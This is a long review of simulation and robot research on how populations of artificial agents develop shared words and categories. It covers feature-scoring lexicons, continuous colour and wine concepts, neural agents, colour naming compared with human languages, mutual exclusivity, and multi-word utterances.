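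The meanings of individual words changed a great deal. In runs with five of the ten channels, one word's strongest feature was a height at game 7,000, a colour at 16,000, a width from 21,000 to 36,000 and a brightness at 40,000. It ended up meaning "narrow, dark, yellow". Another started as "thin" and became "thin, low, bright and red", while a third went from "orange, small and bright" to just "orange". One word lost all its features in one agent's lexicon after 22,000 games, although other agents kept using it.

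The model is also an answer to the objection that comparing occasions of use takes far longer than children seem to need. Wellens and colleagues added a new agent, which only listened, to a population with a settled lexicon. On its first exposure to a new word, the agent interpreted the utterance correctly in 20% of cases, because it understood enough of the other words. This rose to 85% by the second exposure and 100% by the tenth. These figures show that the agent could find the right object among at most four, but not that it had worked out what the speaker meant by the word, which is the standard behind the estimate of 460 exposures.

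The agents also came to rely on the channels where their perceptions agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two robots' measurements of the same object differed on average by 0.02 for green–red and 0.03 for yellow–blue, but by 0.13 and 0.15 for the two position channels. Each robot measured position from where it stood, so an object on one robot's left might be straight ahead for the other. Across the population's words, colour and brightness features had the highest average scores and position features were among the lowest. The agents learned this without a rule about which channels to trust, because a feature lost points in the hearer's lexicon when the speaker perceived it and the hearer did not.

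### Changing the world and the number of features

Whether words end up general or specific depends on how features occur together in the world. Wellens and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each object had five of 50 possible features. They linked some features so that these tended to appear on the same objects, and varied the number of links from none to 400. Without links, the agents' words expressed essentially one feature each after about 10,000 games. With 400 links, words expressed an average of 2.75 features.

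They conclude that the structure of the world, not the model, determines how specific words become. The simulation does show that the world matters, since nothing else changed between conditions. But the model's rules for removing and adding features also push words towards more general and more specific meanings, and this comparison did not vary those rules.

They argue that the model can handle rising uncertainty mainly on the basis of how many scores an agent has to keep. The robot experiment used a fixed number of features, but Loetzsch varied it from 15 to 200 in simulation. With more features, agents invented more words and took longer to align them, but the model still worked. Increasing the number of objects in a scene from 2–5 to 5–8 had almost no effect, and populations of 100 agents also communicated successfully from early on. In the basic simulation, about 2% of games kept failing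 because speakers stretched old words to fit difficult scenes instead of inventing new ones, and some hearers interpreted them differently.

Loetzsch also tested the robots' recordings on agents that stored rival meanings for a word and gave each combination of features a single score. These agents did very well when speaker and hearer received the same robot's view. When each had its own view, their success rate stayed at 60% to 70%. Hearers were still adopting new meanings in 40% of games after game 10,000.

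In one game, both agents took "wofoza" to mean the upper half of the height channel, but the topic did not fall in the upper half from where the hearer stood. The game failed, so both agents lowered the score of a meaning they shared. More than 10% of games failed even though speaker and hearer used the same meaning. Feature-by-feature scoring limits the effect of such failures because a single mismatch affects one feature among several. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the agents with rival meanings also had to construct their own categories, while Wellens and colleagues gave their agents categories.

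### How much depends on the designers

The robots' software divided every channel at the same three points, so all the agents had the same forty features and only had to align their scores. They could still perceive the same object differently. In one scene that Loetzsch describes, the two robots assigned different features to three of the four objects on four of seven channels. But whenever two agents perceived an object alike, they had the same feature available to describe it. Wellens and colleagues point out that their rules work with features from any source, but they did not test the model on agents with different sets of features.

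Fixed boundaries can also separate nearly identical measurements. If one robot measures a width of 0.49 and the other 0.51, the software assigns two different features, and the formula treats them as no more alike than the features for the narrowest and widest regions.

Pointing matters even more, because every rule for changing scores starts from the topic's features. If the hearer learned the wrong topic, it would raise the wrong scores and, after a failure, add the wrong features. Because each change is small, an occasional error should be harmless, but the experiments included neither such errors nor games without feedback. Wellens and colleagues speculate that missing feedback would add less uncertainty than the growing number of combinations does.

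The rules also depend on the built-in cooperation, because a hearer raises the score of whatever the topic and the word have in common, which makes sense only if the speaker was trying to describe the topic. Finally, the reported results come from the same 150 scenes the agents trained on, and all of those scenes showed the same ten objects, so the agents never had to talk about anything new.

### Concepts over continuous values

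Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, removed the fixed boundaries. In their method, a word's concept has three numbers for each channel: a typical value μ, a standard deviation σ that describes how far the values usually spread, and a weight ω between 0 and 1 for the channel's importance. If xᵢ is an object's value on channel i, then

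similarity = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σₖωₖ) · e^(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ).

The exponential is 1 when the object has exactly the typical value and falls smoothly as the distance grows, so a small difference in measurement now makes a small difference to the fit. One population developed the word "zapose" for wines. In one agent's concept for the word, residual sugar was the only channel that kept any weight, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a standard deviation of 1.39. A wine with 12.34 grams has a similarity of 1 to this concept, a wine with 13.73 grams about 0.37, and a wine with 15.12 grams about 0.14.

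Agents utter one word at a time. Each word has a concept and an overall score for past success. The speaker considers only the words that fit the topic better than they fit any other object in view. For each of these, it multiplies the overall score by the margin in fit between the topic and the closest other object, and it utters the word with the highest result. If no word qualifies, the speaker invents one. The new word takes the topic's measurements as its typical values, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 0.5 on every channel. A hearer that does not know the word adopts it in the same way, using its own measurements.

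After a successful game, Botoko Ekila and colleagues have both agents make three changes.

- They raise the word's overall score by 0.1 and lower the scores of competing words, by more when a competitor's concept is similar.
- They update the typical values and standard deviations to include the new example.
- They look for the set of channels that best separates the topic from the other objects, raise the weights of those channels and lower the rest.

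After a wrong guess, both agents lower the word's overall score by 0.1, and only the hearer updates its concept.

The weights fall much faster than they rise. A channel that starts at 0.5 goes up to about 0.62 if it helps once, but down to about 0.08 if it does not. After that drop, it has to help five times to get back to 0.5. Concepts therefore tend to lose channels quickly and keep only a few.

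The weight rule here increases a channel's weight when it helps tell the topic apart from the other objects, whereas the robots raised a feature's score whenever the topic had it, even if every other object had it too. The competition between words is also new. The robots had no rule against synonyms, and Loetzsch found that larger populations of such agents ended up with larger lexicons.

The experiments used three datasets: images of simple geometric objects with 20 channels, chemical analyses of wines with 11, and credit card transactions with 28. Ten agents played a million games on each, with three to ten objects in view, and the researchers then tested them on objects they had not seen. They succeeded in 99.6% to 99.8% of these games on all three datasets. Coherence, the share of games in which the hearer would have chosen the same word as the speaker, was 94% for the images, 89% for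 the wines and 88% for the transactions, with about 50 words in use.

The population needed a lot of practice with the images. Its success rate was about 90% after 50,000 games, or 10,000 per agent, which is more than twice as many as each agent played in the robot experiment. The comparison is rough because the agents in that experiment discussed ten objects, while these discussed many thousands.

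In another test, the agents learned from scenes in which cubes and cylinders had separate sets of colours. When the researchers then swapped the colours, success stayed at 99.6%, because a word that depends on a few channels still works when the others change.

An experimenter can read the concepts directly, but understanding them depends on what the channels represent. "Zapose" describes fairly sweet wines. "Bogezi", from the credit card data, describes a range of values on a statistical combination of the original measurements. This definition is just as exact but has no obvious meaning to a person.

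### Noise, broken sensors and different sensors

Botoko Ekila and colleagues then made the agents' perceptions differ, using the image dataset.

| Condition | Success | Hearer would choose the same word |
|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same 20 sensors | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| All agents have the same 10 sensors | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| Each agent has its own random 19 of 20 | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| Each agent has its own random 10 of 20 | 85.6% | 59.0% |
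| Each agent loses 1 random sensor halfway | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Each agent loses 10 random sensors halfway | 90.0% | 66.6% |
| Fixed calibration error, small | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| Fixed calibration error, large | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| New error in every game, small | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| New error in every game, large | 87.0% | 46.6% |

Having only ten sensors did almost no harm when all agents had the same ten. When each agent had its own random ten, two agents shared five on average, and success fell to 86%. These agents chose the same word in only 59% of games, since each tended to prefer words that suited its own sensors. Success was higher than agreement because a hearer can understand a word it would not have chosen.

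Constant calibration errors made no difference, however large. An agent whose camera always reads too bright learns typical values that are too bright by the same amount, so its words still fit the objects it sees. Its partner never sees those values and doesn't need to match them. This is an advantage over fixed boundaries, where the same error could push an object into a different feature.

Errors that change from game to game are harder, because an agent cannot learn to compensate for them. In the test that Botoko Ekila and colleagues describe, each agent is given one random error per sensor at the start of a game. This shifts all the objects in the scene together, so the differences between them stay the same. For the QRIO robots, by contrast, shadows and viewing angles affected each object differently. The test results therefore do not show how well the method would handle two real cameras.

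When agents lost sensors halfway through a million games, their success dropped, then partly recovered as they adapted their words. With ten sensors lost, they did better than agents that had lacked those sensors from the start (90% success against 86%), but with one lost, they did marginally worse (98.3% against 98.5%). The researchers conclude from this comparison that an established language remains useful after the damage, though only the ten-sensor result supports that.

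Agents learned to describe the images with 99.6% success, then played a million games about wines. When they switched to wines, their success dropped to zero and they invented a new set of words. After the wine games, they could still describe the images with 99.6% success. They had made little use of the old words in the wine games, so they had little reason to change them. A harder test of memory would make agents reuse the same words in a changed world.

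### The same choice of words in neural networks

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) applies the speaker's rule to neural networks. The agents learn to turn each object and each word into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists measures how well the word fits the object. As before, the speaker favours words that fit the topic better than they fit the other objects. The agents start with 100 symbols that have no settled meaning, rather than inventing words as they go. Unlike the entry for "murifo", these lists are not made up of named features, so an experimenter can't read a word's meaning from them.

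Toquebiau and colleagues also tested speakers that ignored the other objects and chose words only by how well they fit the topic. With three colours in view, success fell from 99% to 85%. With ten photographs of faces, it fell from 97% to 38%, and with ten photographs of everyday scenes, it fell from 97% to 10%, no better than guessing. A word that fits the topic is more likely to fit another object too when there are more objects in view.

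The method also worked in much larger populations than the earlier experiments had used. With 1,000 agents and two objects in view, 96% of games succeeded after each agent had played about 100,000. By then, two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol 92% of the time.

These agents adjust their meanings after every game, as the robots did. In neural network experiments, two agents more often play a batch of games together and make one averaged adjustment at the end. When Toquebiau and colleagues tried batches of 10, 100 and 500 games on the face photographs, success and agreement both fell as the batches grew, partly because agents spent longer with one partner. But with batches of 10 and 100, agents that stayed with the same partner and adjusted after each game did better than those that adjusted only at the end.

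## Forming colour categories and colour words together

The QRIO robots' software had already divided every channel, so the robots did not have to work out where "narrow" ends and "wide" begins. An agent without ready-made features has to form its own categories. Agents that do this separately may end up with different categories, but a word can only work if the agents share the category it names. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, proposed that words and categories shape each other, and tested the idea on colour.

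Colour is a convenient test case because its physics is well understood and anthropologists have recorded how speakers of many languages name it. Researchers disagree about why people who speak the same language share colour categories. Nativists hold that people are born with them. Empiricists hold that people learn them separately but arrive at the same ones because they have similar eyes and live in similar surroundings. Culturalists think people also need to communicate to align their categories. Steels and Belpaeme simulated all three positions to learn how best to design robots, and took no side on which is true of people.

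### Telling one colour from the others

The simulation used 1,269 Munsell chips, the standard colour samples that anthropologists use in naming studies. Every agent converted measurements of the light each chip reflects into the same three numbers: lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. These are coordinates in a colour space called CIE L\*a\*b\*, where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person.

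A category consists of one or more units, each centred on a point in colour space. If a colour x has coordinates xᵢ and unit j has its centre at mⱼᵢ, the unit's response is

zⱼ(x) = e^(−½ Σᵢ ((xᵢ − mⱼᵢ)/σ)²).

A unit's response is 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ. The category's total response is the weighted sum w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + …, with weights between 0 and 1. An agent assigns each colour to the category that responds most strongly. A category with several units can cover an irregular region.

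Agents form categories by playing discrimination games, which need no partner. An agent sees four chips, one of which is the topic, and assigns each chip to a category. It succeeds if no other chip falls into the topic's category. Suppose it has only a "warm" and a "cool" category, and the topic is an orange chip beside a red, a green and a blue one. Orange and red are both warm, so the game fails. Steels and Belpaeme give the agent these rules:

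- After a failure, an agent whose success rate is below 95% creates a new category centred on the topic. An agent with a higher success rate adds a unit at the topic to its best-matching category.
- After a success, the agent raises the weight of each unit in the successful category in proportion to its response to the topic.
- After every game, all weights shrink slightly, so unused categories fade.

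Ten agents played 1,000 of these games between them, with chips at least 50 units apart in colour space, and reached a success rate of almost 100%.

### How words change categories

The guessing game works much like the robots' games, but the speaker first plays a discrimination game to find a category that singles out the topic. It then says the word it associates most strongly with that category. The hearer looks up the category it associates most strongly with the word and points to the chip that best fits that category.

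Each link between a word and a category starts with a strength of 0.5, which changes with the outcome. After a success, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used by 0.1. A hearer that has just learned the topic links the word to one of its own categories that distinguishes the topic. If it has no such category, it creates one.

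The outcome also affects the categories, whose weights now rise only when communication succeeds. A category that separates colours well but leads to misunderstandings gains no weight and gradually fades. Success can also shift a category. Suppose a hearer's category for a word has one unit at crimson and another at orange-red, and speakers mostly use the word for orange-red chips. The orange-red unit gains more weight with each success, which moves the category towards the speakers' usage. Categories also influence words, because an agent that forms a new category then needs a word for it.

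After 10,000 games, or about 2,000 per agent, a population of ten agents succeeded in about 90% of its games.

### Innate, learned and coordinated categories

To model the nativist position, Steels and Belpaeme encoded each agent's categories in "colour genes" that could not change during its lifetime. After each generation, the half of the population that was best at telling colours apart survived, and each survivor produced one copy, which could have a random mutation. A mutation could add or remove a category or a unit within one.

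To compare agents, the researchers measured category variance, the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, which is zero if all the sets are identical. They ran five separate populations under each condition.

| How agents got their categories | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Individual learning, no language | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
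| Genetic evolution, no language | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |
| Learning with language | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

Individual learners could all tell the chips apart, but they used different categories. Both evolution and language made the categories within a population nearly identical. Evolution was much slower to adapt when new colours appeared, taking about 20 generations, while individual learners needed a couple of dozen games. Two commentators, Westbury and Hollis, pointed out that the design helped evolution produce shared categories, because small populations, surviving parents and lower mutation rates for successful agents all favour convergence on a single solution. Steels and Belpaeme agreed that the model was extremely simple.

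Separate populations developed different categories even with language, as a culturalist would expect. But they differed less from one another than two individual learners in the same population did. Steels and Belpaeme do not discuss this smaller difference. It may partly reflect how many categories the agents had, since the measure adds up distances across categories.

The chips are spread fairly evenly over the range of colours, which puts the empiricist position at a disadvantage. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated the individual learning with 25,000 pixels from photographs of nature and 25,000 from photographs of cities. Agents' categories became more alike, but clear differences remained. A standard clustering algorithm gave a similar result, with about half the variance it produced from evenly spread colours. The researchers concluded that robots should not learn categories before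 words, because the categories would then differ too much for communication.

### Objections from research on people

In *Learning colour words is slow*, one of the commentaries published with the study, Vogt and Smith object that the agents learn faster than children and get more help. They cite an estimate that children need over 1,000 trials to learn "red", "green" and "yellow", and think children learn by comparing the occasions on which each word is used. Simulated agents that learn this way, without feedback, are also slower than the study's agents, and their categories vary more.

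Steels and Belpaeme reply that their agents never correct each other's words. The agents only find out whether communication worked, just as a mother who asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll can tell that it failed. They add that people can align their categories within a single conversation, and that a slow learner might never establish a shared language under realistic conditions. In their own tests with robots, comparing the occasions on which a word was used did not make categories similar enough.

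This supports using feedback but does not explain why children, who also get feedback, take so long. The difference in speed is hard to judge because the agents, which played about 2,000 games each, had to invent a vocabulary together, whereas children learn an existing one.

Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that the agents all see colour identically, whereas people's colour vision varies and some people are colour-blind. The agents' colour space also builds in human vision, because it determines which mixtures of light look the same to them. Agents with a honeybee's vision would form very different categories.

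In reply, Steels and Belpaeme report an experiment by their student Joris Bleys, who compared five populations of 20 agents with identical perception and five in which each agent's perception varied randomly. Communicative success developed in the same way in both, but category variance was higher in the mixed populations (6.45) than in the uniform ones (3.18). The result supports their claim that agents can communicate without seeing alike. It also supports another critic, Kotchoubey, who argues that agreement in word use does not prove that speakers have similar categories. But the experiment does not cover colour blindness, which removes some distinctions altogether.

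The strongest evidence against the simulations came from a commentary by Webster and Kay, which pointed out that speakers of the same language differ greatly in which colours they pick as the best examples. The wavelength people choose as pure green varies by more than 80 nanometres, so one person's green may be another's yellow or blue. In data from 110 languages, the best examples of colours varied much more between speakers of one language than between the averages for different languages. The simulations produced the opposite pattern, with near-identical categories within a population and large differences between populations.

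Steels and Belpaeme accepted this finding and had seen similar variation when they asked people to play guessing games. They narrowed their claim from whole languages to groups who talk to one another repeatedly, such as a family or a team of architects. They predicted that categories would converge within such groups, but acknowledged there was almost no evidence on this.

### Do the categories resemble human ones?

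Agents can agree with one another and still divide up colours differently from people. Steels and Belpaeme compared human colour categories with those the clustering algorithm extracted from colour samples. The correlation was 0.62 for natural scenes, 0.58 for cities and 0.56 for random colours, so sampling from real surroundings seemed to make little difference.

Bleys (2015), in *Language strategies for the domain of colour*, changed that conclusion with a stricter test, using 100 chips that English speakers had named unanimously. Categories from natural scenes gave the right name to 45 chips and those from city scenes to 48, compared with 20 for those from evenly distributed colours. The method was crude, since even the English categories scored only 83. A different colour space raised the first three scores to 68, 61 and 39, so the results depend on how the agents represent colour as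 well as on what they see.

Bleys also tested whether language makes agents' colour categories more like human ones, and found that it brought the agents' categories into line with one another but hardly any closer to human ones. Populations of ten agents formed categories either alone or through language, in 105 runs of each kind. Bleys plotted where the categories clustered on the Munsell chart and compared the ten highest peaks with those in the data from 110 human languages, measuring the largest distance from any peak to the nearest one in the other set. Language reduced this distance only from 5.39 to 5.10 with evenly distributed colours, and with natural colours the distance was 7.00 with or without language.

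In another experiment, Bleys used recordings from humanoid robots that saw the same 20 objects from different positions. Populations of agents could form at most eight categories and were tested on 86 chips from the eight English colour categories represented among the objects. Agents taught by a simulated English speaker named about 73 chips correctly. Populations that invented their own categories from the robots' separate views named 46 correctly, and populations that looked at random Munsell chips named 31. The robots' objects happened to be good examples of English colours, which guided the agents towards English categories without a teacher.

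Bleys gave agents the English colour categories and found that they communicated better when they could adjust the categories as they played than when the categories were fixed. This suggests that human categories were not the best ones for the agents' purposes.

### Small vocabularies and precise descriptions

More recently, researchers have studied whether neural networks develop efficient colour vocabularies. Having more colour words lets a speaker be more precise but makes the vocabulary harder to learn. Researchers measure this trade-off using complexity and accuracy. Complexity is how much information a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind. If there are sixteen equally common colours, a word carries 0 bits if it covers all of them, 1 bit if it covers eight, and 4 bits if it covers only one. Accuracy is how closely the hearer can reconstruct the speaker's colour from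 the word.

A vocabulary is efficient if no other vocabulary of the same complexity is more accurate. A vocabulary of two words that each cover eight neighbouring shades is more accurate than one whose two words each cover eight shades scattered at random, although both have a complexity of 1 bit.

*A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) found that two agents learning from rewards reached a nearly optimal trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) found that neural networks balanced the two much as human languages do. This balance depended on the networks using discrete signals, like words, so Chaabouni and colleagues argue that efficiency is a general property of discrete communication and does not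 require human biology.

*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) showed, however, that many highly efficient colour vocabularies look unlike human ones. The vocabularies of its artificial networks became more like human ones when the networks both communicated and passed the language on to new learners. Neither process alone had as clear an effect.

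### Neural agents that start with English

Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025), in *NeLLCom-Lex*, started neural agents with a human vocabulary and studied how it changed with use. They trained a speaker and a listener on data from a game in which people had described one of three colours to a partner, holding back 3,000 of the 15,434 successful one-word descriptions for testing. The agents then played with each other and learned from whether the listener succeeded. Like people, the agents learned to choose words to suit the context. People called one chip "green" beside grey and blue, but "sage" beside two other greens.

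But their categories became scattered, whereas human colour categories are roughly convex: if two shades have the same name, so do the shades between them. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) suspected that a speaker and its only listener were making private agreements, so they had the speaker play with 1, 5 or 30 listeners in turn. To check whether too little practice with rare words was the cause, they also copied the examples of these words until each word had at least 100 or 200. They repeated each condition ten times.

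The table below reports four properties of the vocabularies. Informativeness is higher when speakers use words that cover a narrower range of colours. Convexity measures what share of the smallest convex region around a word's colours the word covers, averaged over all words. Drift is the average distance in colour space between an agent's typical colour for a word and the typical human colour for it.

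| Training | Minimum examples per word | Success | Words used | Informativeness | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | none | 87% | 13.6 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Human examples only | 100 | 86% | 28.6 | 3.21 | 0.60 | 12.2 |
| Human examples only | 200 | 87% | 35.9 | 3.36 | 0.42 | 12.2 |
| Then play, 1 listener | none | 94% | 31.8 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Then play, 1 listener | 100 | 94% | 39.0 | 2.68 | 0.22 | 35.1 |
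| Then play, 1 listener | 200 | 94% | 42.6 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| Then play, 5 listeners | none | 93% | 23.6 | 2.48 | 0.28 | 42.0 |
| Then play, 5 listeners | 100 | 93% | 31.4 | 2.49 | 0.30 | 37.4 |
| Then play, 5 listeners | 200 | 93% | 37.6 | 2.54 | 0.26 | 28.5 |
| Then play, 30 listeners | none | 92% | 21.7 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Then play, 30 listeners | 100 | 92% | 29.7 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
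| Then play, 30 listeners | 200 | 93% | 37.2 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| People | – | 100% | 49.0 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

(People score 100% because the data include only their successful games.)

Playing together made the agents more successful but moved their words away from English. Without extra examples of rare words, this drift roughly quadrupled with one listener and was higher still, at 49.2 units, with 30. That is about the minimum distance between the chips in Steels and Belpaeme's discrimination games, so many words had come to stand for clearly different colours. More listeners made the categories more convex but tended to increase drift, so a group can settle on well-formed categories that are further from the human ones.

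Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners and at least 100 examples per word the most human-like combination overall, but that judgement depends on how much weight convexity is given. Of the agents that played, those with one listener and at least 200 examples per word were closest to people in vocabulary size, informativeness and drift, though their categories were the least convex.

Adding listeners also reduced the speaker's time with each one, because the total amount of play was fixed at 30 passes through the training data. A speaker with 30 listeners had only one pass with each. The higher convexity may come from the variety of partners, as the researchers suggest, or from too little time with any of them to form private agreements.

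## How words such as "colour" and "red" help fix each other

Steels and Belpaeme's simulated agents perceived only colour, so a hearer never had to work out whether a new word named a colour. A child, or a robot that also perceives size and shape, must work this out, and the task looks circular. To learn that "red" names a colour, the learner seems to need the idea that speakers sort things by colour. But nobody can point to colour in general, and the obvious way to explain "colour" is to list examples such as "red" and "blue".

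A learner needs only partial knowledge to break the circle. Suppose the learner listens to two speakers of a settled language. One points to an object and asks "wabe?", and the other replies with a single word.

| Exchange | Object | Reply to "wabe?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large red ball | "tomiru" |
| 2 | Large blue ball | "sodipa" |
| 3 | Small red ball | "tomiru" |
| 4 | Small green cone | "kelu" |

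The reply changes between exchanges 1 and 2, which differ only in colour, but not between 1 and 3, which differ only in size. A learner who assumes that "wabe?" always refers to the same channel can conclude that it refers to colour, that "tomiru" means red and that "sodipa" means blue. When "kelu" comes up in reply to "wabe?", the learner can tell at once that it is a colour word and so means green. Without the question, "kelu" could equally have meant small or cone-shaped.

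The learner began without knowing any of the four words, but it needed to perceive colour separately from size and shape. It still doesn't know how far each word extends, for example whether "tomiru" covers orange.

A word that an agent already knows can also rule out possible meanings for a new one, and the words in an utterance can each describe different features of the topic. Simulations have mostly tested these effects separately.

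### Excluding meanings that already have a word

Andrew Smith (2003), in *Evolving Communication through the Inference of Meaning*, describes experiments in which the psychologists Markman and Wachtel showed young children a familiar object, such as a banana, beside an unfamiliar one, such as a pair of tongs. They asked each child to "show me the x", with a nonsense syllable in place of x, and the children usually chose the unfamiliar object. Markman and Wachtel suggested that children expect an object whose name they know to have no other name, an assumption called mutual exclusivity.

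The strong form of the assumption would make "red" harder to learn, because the red ball already has the name "ball". A weaker form requires only that no two words have the same meaning, so "red" and "ball" can both apply to one object.

*Stochastic dynamics of lexicon learning in an uncertain and nonuniform world* (Reisenauer, Smith and Blythe, 2013) calculates how much the weaker form speeds up cross-situational learning. Once the learner in this model identifies a word's meaning, it rules out that meaning for every other word. Suppose "tomiru" could still mean red or near, and "sodipa" could mean blue or red. If the learner discovers that another word means near, then "tomiru" must mean red, so "sodipa" must mean blue. Reisenauer and colleagues call such a chain an avalanche.

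Words can also block each other. If "tomiru" and "sodipa" could each mean either red or blue, the learner cannot settle one without first settling the other. This "candidate loop" lasts until someone uses one of the words and the wrong colour doesn't come to mind. Reisenauer and colleagues prove that the learner knows the whole lexicon exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It has heard every word at least once.
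- It has excluded every meaning for which the language has no word.
- No candidate loops remain.

To see the reason for the last condition, suppose the learner meets the other two but has not settled some word. One of that word's wrong candidates must be the meaning of another unsettled word, or the learner would have removed it. The same is true of that other word, and so on. There are finitely many words, so the chain must eventually return to a word already in it.

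Loops last longest when the same wrong meaning keeps accompanying a word. In the version that Reisenauer and colleagues analyse, the nth most common word occurs 1/n times as often as the commonest, and the meanings of common words are also the commonest wrong guesses for other words. The last loop to break is then the one between the two commonest words. Let a be the probability that the most persistent wrong meaning comes to mind at any one use. Each use of either word breaks the loop with probability 1 − a, and the two words together occur 1.5 times as often as the commonest alone. The rarest of W words occurs 1/W times as often as the commonest. The loop therefore outlasts the wait for the rarest word only if

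1.5(1 − a) < 1/W, which means a > 1 − 2/(3W).

With 60,000 words, the learner needs only about as long as it takes to hear every word once, provided the wrong meaning is missing from at least one use in 90,000. No learner could be faster. If the wrong meaning is missing less often, learning slows down but is still more than 60,000 times faster than without the assumption.

Mutual exclusivity thus deals with the case that caused trouble in earlier calculations, where a word's true meaning nearly always appeared with the same wrong one. Holehouse and Blythe, who model a learner that forgets, also conclude that the assumption helps most when the most common wrong guesses are the meanings of common words. This is presumably because the learner identifies common words early and can then rule out their meanings for other words.

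These figures describe an ideal learner that never misses the true meaning, never settles on a wrong one, and rechecks all its unfinished entries whenever it learns a word. In the 60,000-word version, every wrong meaning also belongs to some other word. "Undetached rabbit part" has no word of its own, so mutual exclusivity could not rule it out.

Andrew Smith tested the assumption on agents that form their own categories and get no pointing or feedback, like the agents that used "jch". When the hearer meets a new word, it follows these steps:

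1. It sets aside every object in view that it could already pick out with a word it knows.
2. It looks for meanings that would distinguish one of the remaining objects from everything else in view, and chooses the one in which it has most confidence.
3. If it has no such meaning, it tries to split a category to create one, and links the new word to the result.

A new word can therefore prompt the hearer to form a new category. The speaker forms categories when it fails to tell a topic from the other objects, either by splitting a channel at random or by making only splits that would have helped. The table gives results for agents with five channels in a world whose objects fall into clusters, averaged over 50 runs. Similarity is 1 when the agents' categories are identical.

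| How agents split channels | Mutual exclusivity | Similarity of categories | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | no | 0.71 | 94% |
| At random | yes (speaker splits at random) | 0.35 | 81% |
| Only where it helps | no | 0.83 | 91% |
| Only where it helps | yes (speaker splits where it helps) | 0.92 | 90% |

Smith concludes that mutual exclusivity lets agents communicate well even when their categories differ greatly, as in the second row. This is because speakers prefer general meanings, and the hearer forms only a few categories, most of them general. The agents therefore tend to use the categories they share.

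But agents that did not assume mutual exclusivity did at least as well. They also formed all their categories before they began to communicate, and both used the speaker's method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the assumption. The 81% shows that agents can succeed without similar categories, but it does not show that assuming mutual exclusivity helps them succeed.

### Dividing the features between words

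A familiar word can narrow down the meaning of a new word in the same sentence. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) discusses two studies in which children heard the unfamiliar word "chromium" in the phrase "not the red tray, the chromium one". Over half showed some memory of the word six to ten weeks later, and all of those children had learned that it was a colour word. Carey attributes this to the contrast with "red" and to the two trays differing only in colour.

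Loetzsch gave simulated agents a precise rule for learning from several words at once. Each object had 10 of 15 ready-made features, and each scene contained two to five objects. A single feature distinguished the topic from the other objects in only 55% of scenes. When one word had to express a whole combination of features, about half the games still failed after several thousand attempts. Loetzsch then let each word express one feature and let speakers combine words.

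Suppose the topic is a small red block, and the scene also contains a large red ball and a small blue block. No single feature distinguishes the topic from both other objects, so the speaker says "tomiru lepa". The hearer already knows that "tomiru" means red. After the speaker points to the topic, the hearer looks for combinations of features that include red and fit only that object. Both "red and small" and "red and square" qualify, so it stores small and square as rival meanings of "lepa". If it had known neither word, it would have stored nothing, because it could not tell which word went with which feature. The QRIO robots used a looser version of this rule, linking a new word to every feature of the topic that the known words had not expressed.

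Ten agents reached complete success after about 4,000 games and ended up with one word for each feature. Before then, a word's score often changed because of the other words used with it. In one game, both agents took "lawabe" to mean the same feature but disagreed about "dolage", the other word in the utterance. The hearer chose the wrong object, and neither agent could tell which word had caused the mistake, so both lowered the scores of both words. In another game, the agents disagreed about a word but the hearer still chose the right object, so each agent strengthened its own meaning for the word.

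Loetzsch next allowed a word to mean any combination of features, so a hearer also had to guess how many features a new word covered. Agents gave the word "gesino" 36 wrong meanings before the population settled on one feature around game 10,000. Nearly all words still ended up with a single feature. A word for "red" is useful in more scenes than a word for "red and small", so it gets more chances to gain points.

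This version still reached complete success with two to five objects in view. With four to seven objects, speakers needed longer descriptions, and the population had not developed a stable lexicon after 80,000 games. Agents that scored each feature separately had coped with even larger scenes. Hearing several words together therefore helps only if the hearer can also keep the number of competing meanings manageable.

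### Asking for an attribute, answering with a value

Neither Smith's nor Loetzsch's agents had words for whole channels, such as "colour". Kottur, Moura and colleagues designed a game in which such words would be useful (*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, 2017). Several groups had recently reported that neural networks given no human examples developed languages people could interpret. Kottur and colleagues wanted to know what conditions this required.

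The game has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the asker, does not see it but has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the asker sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. The asker then names the two values, for example "purple, square", and both agents receive the same reward or penalty.

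The agents were small neural networks that started without a language. The researchers trained them on 80% of the objects and tested them on the other 20%, about 13 objects that combined familiar values in new ways. In every condition, the agents answered perfectly on the training objects.

| Asker's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both values right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
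|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

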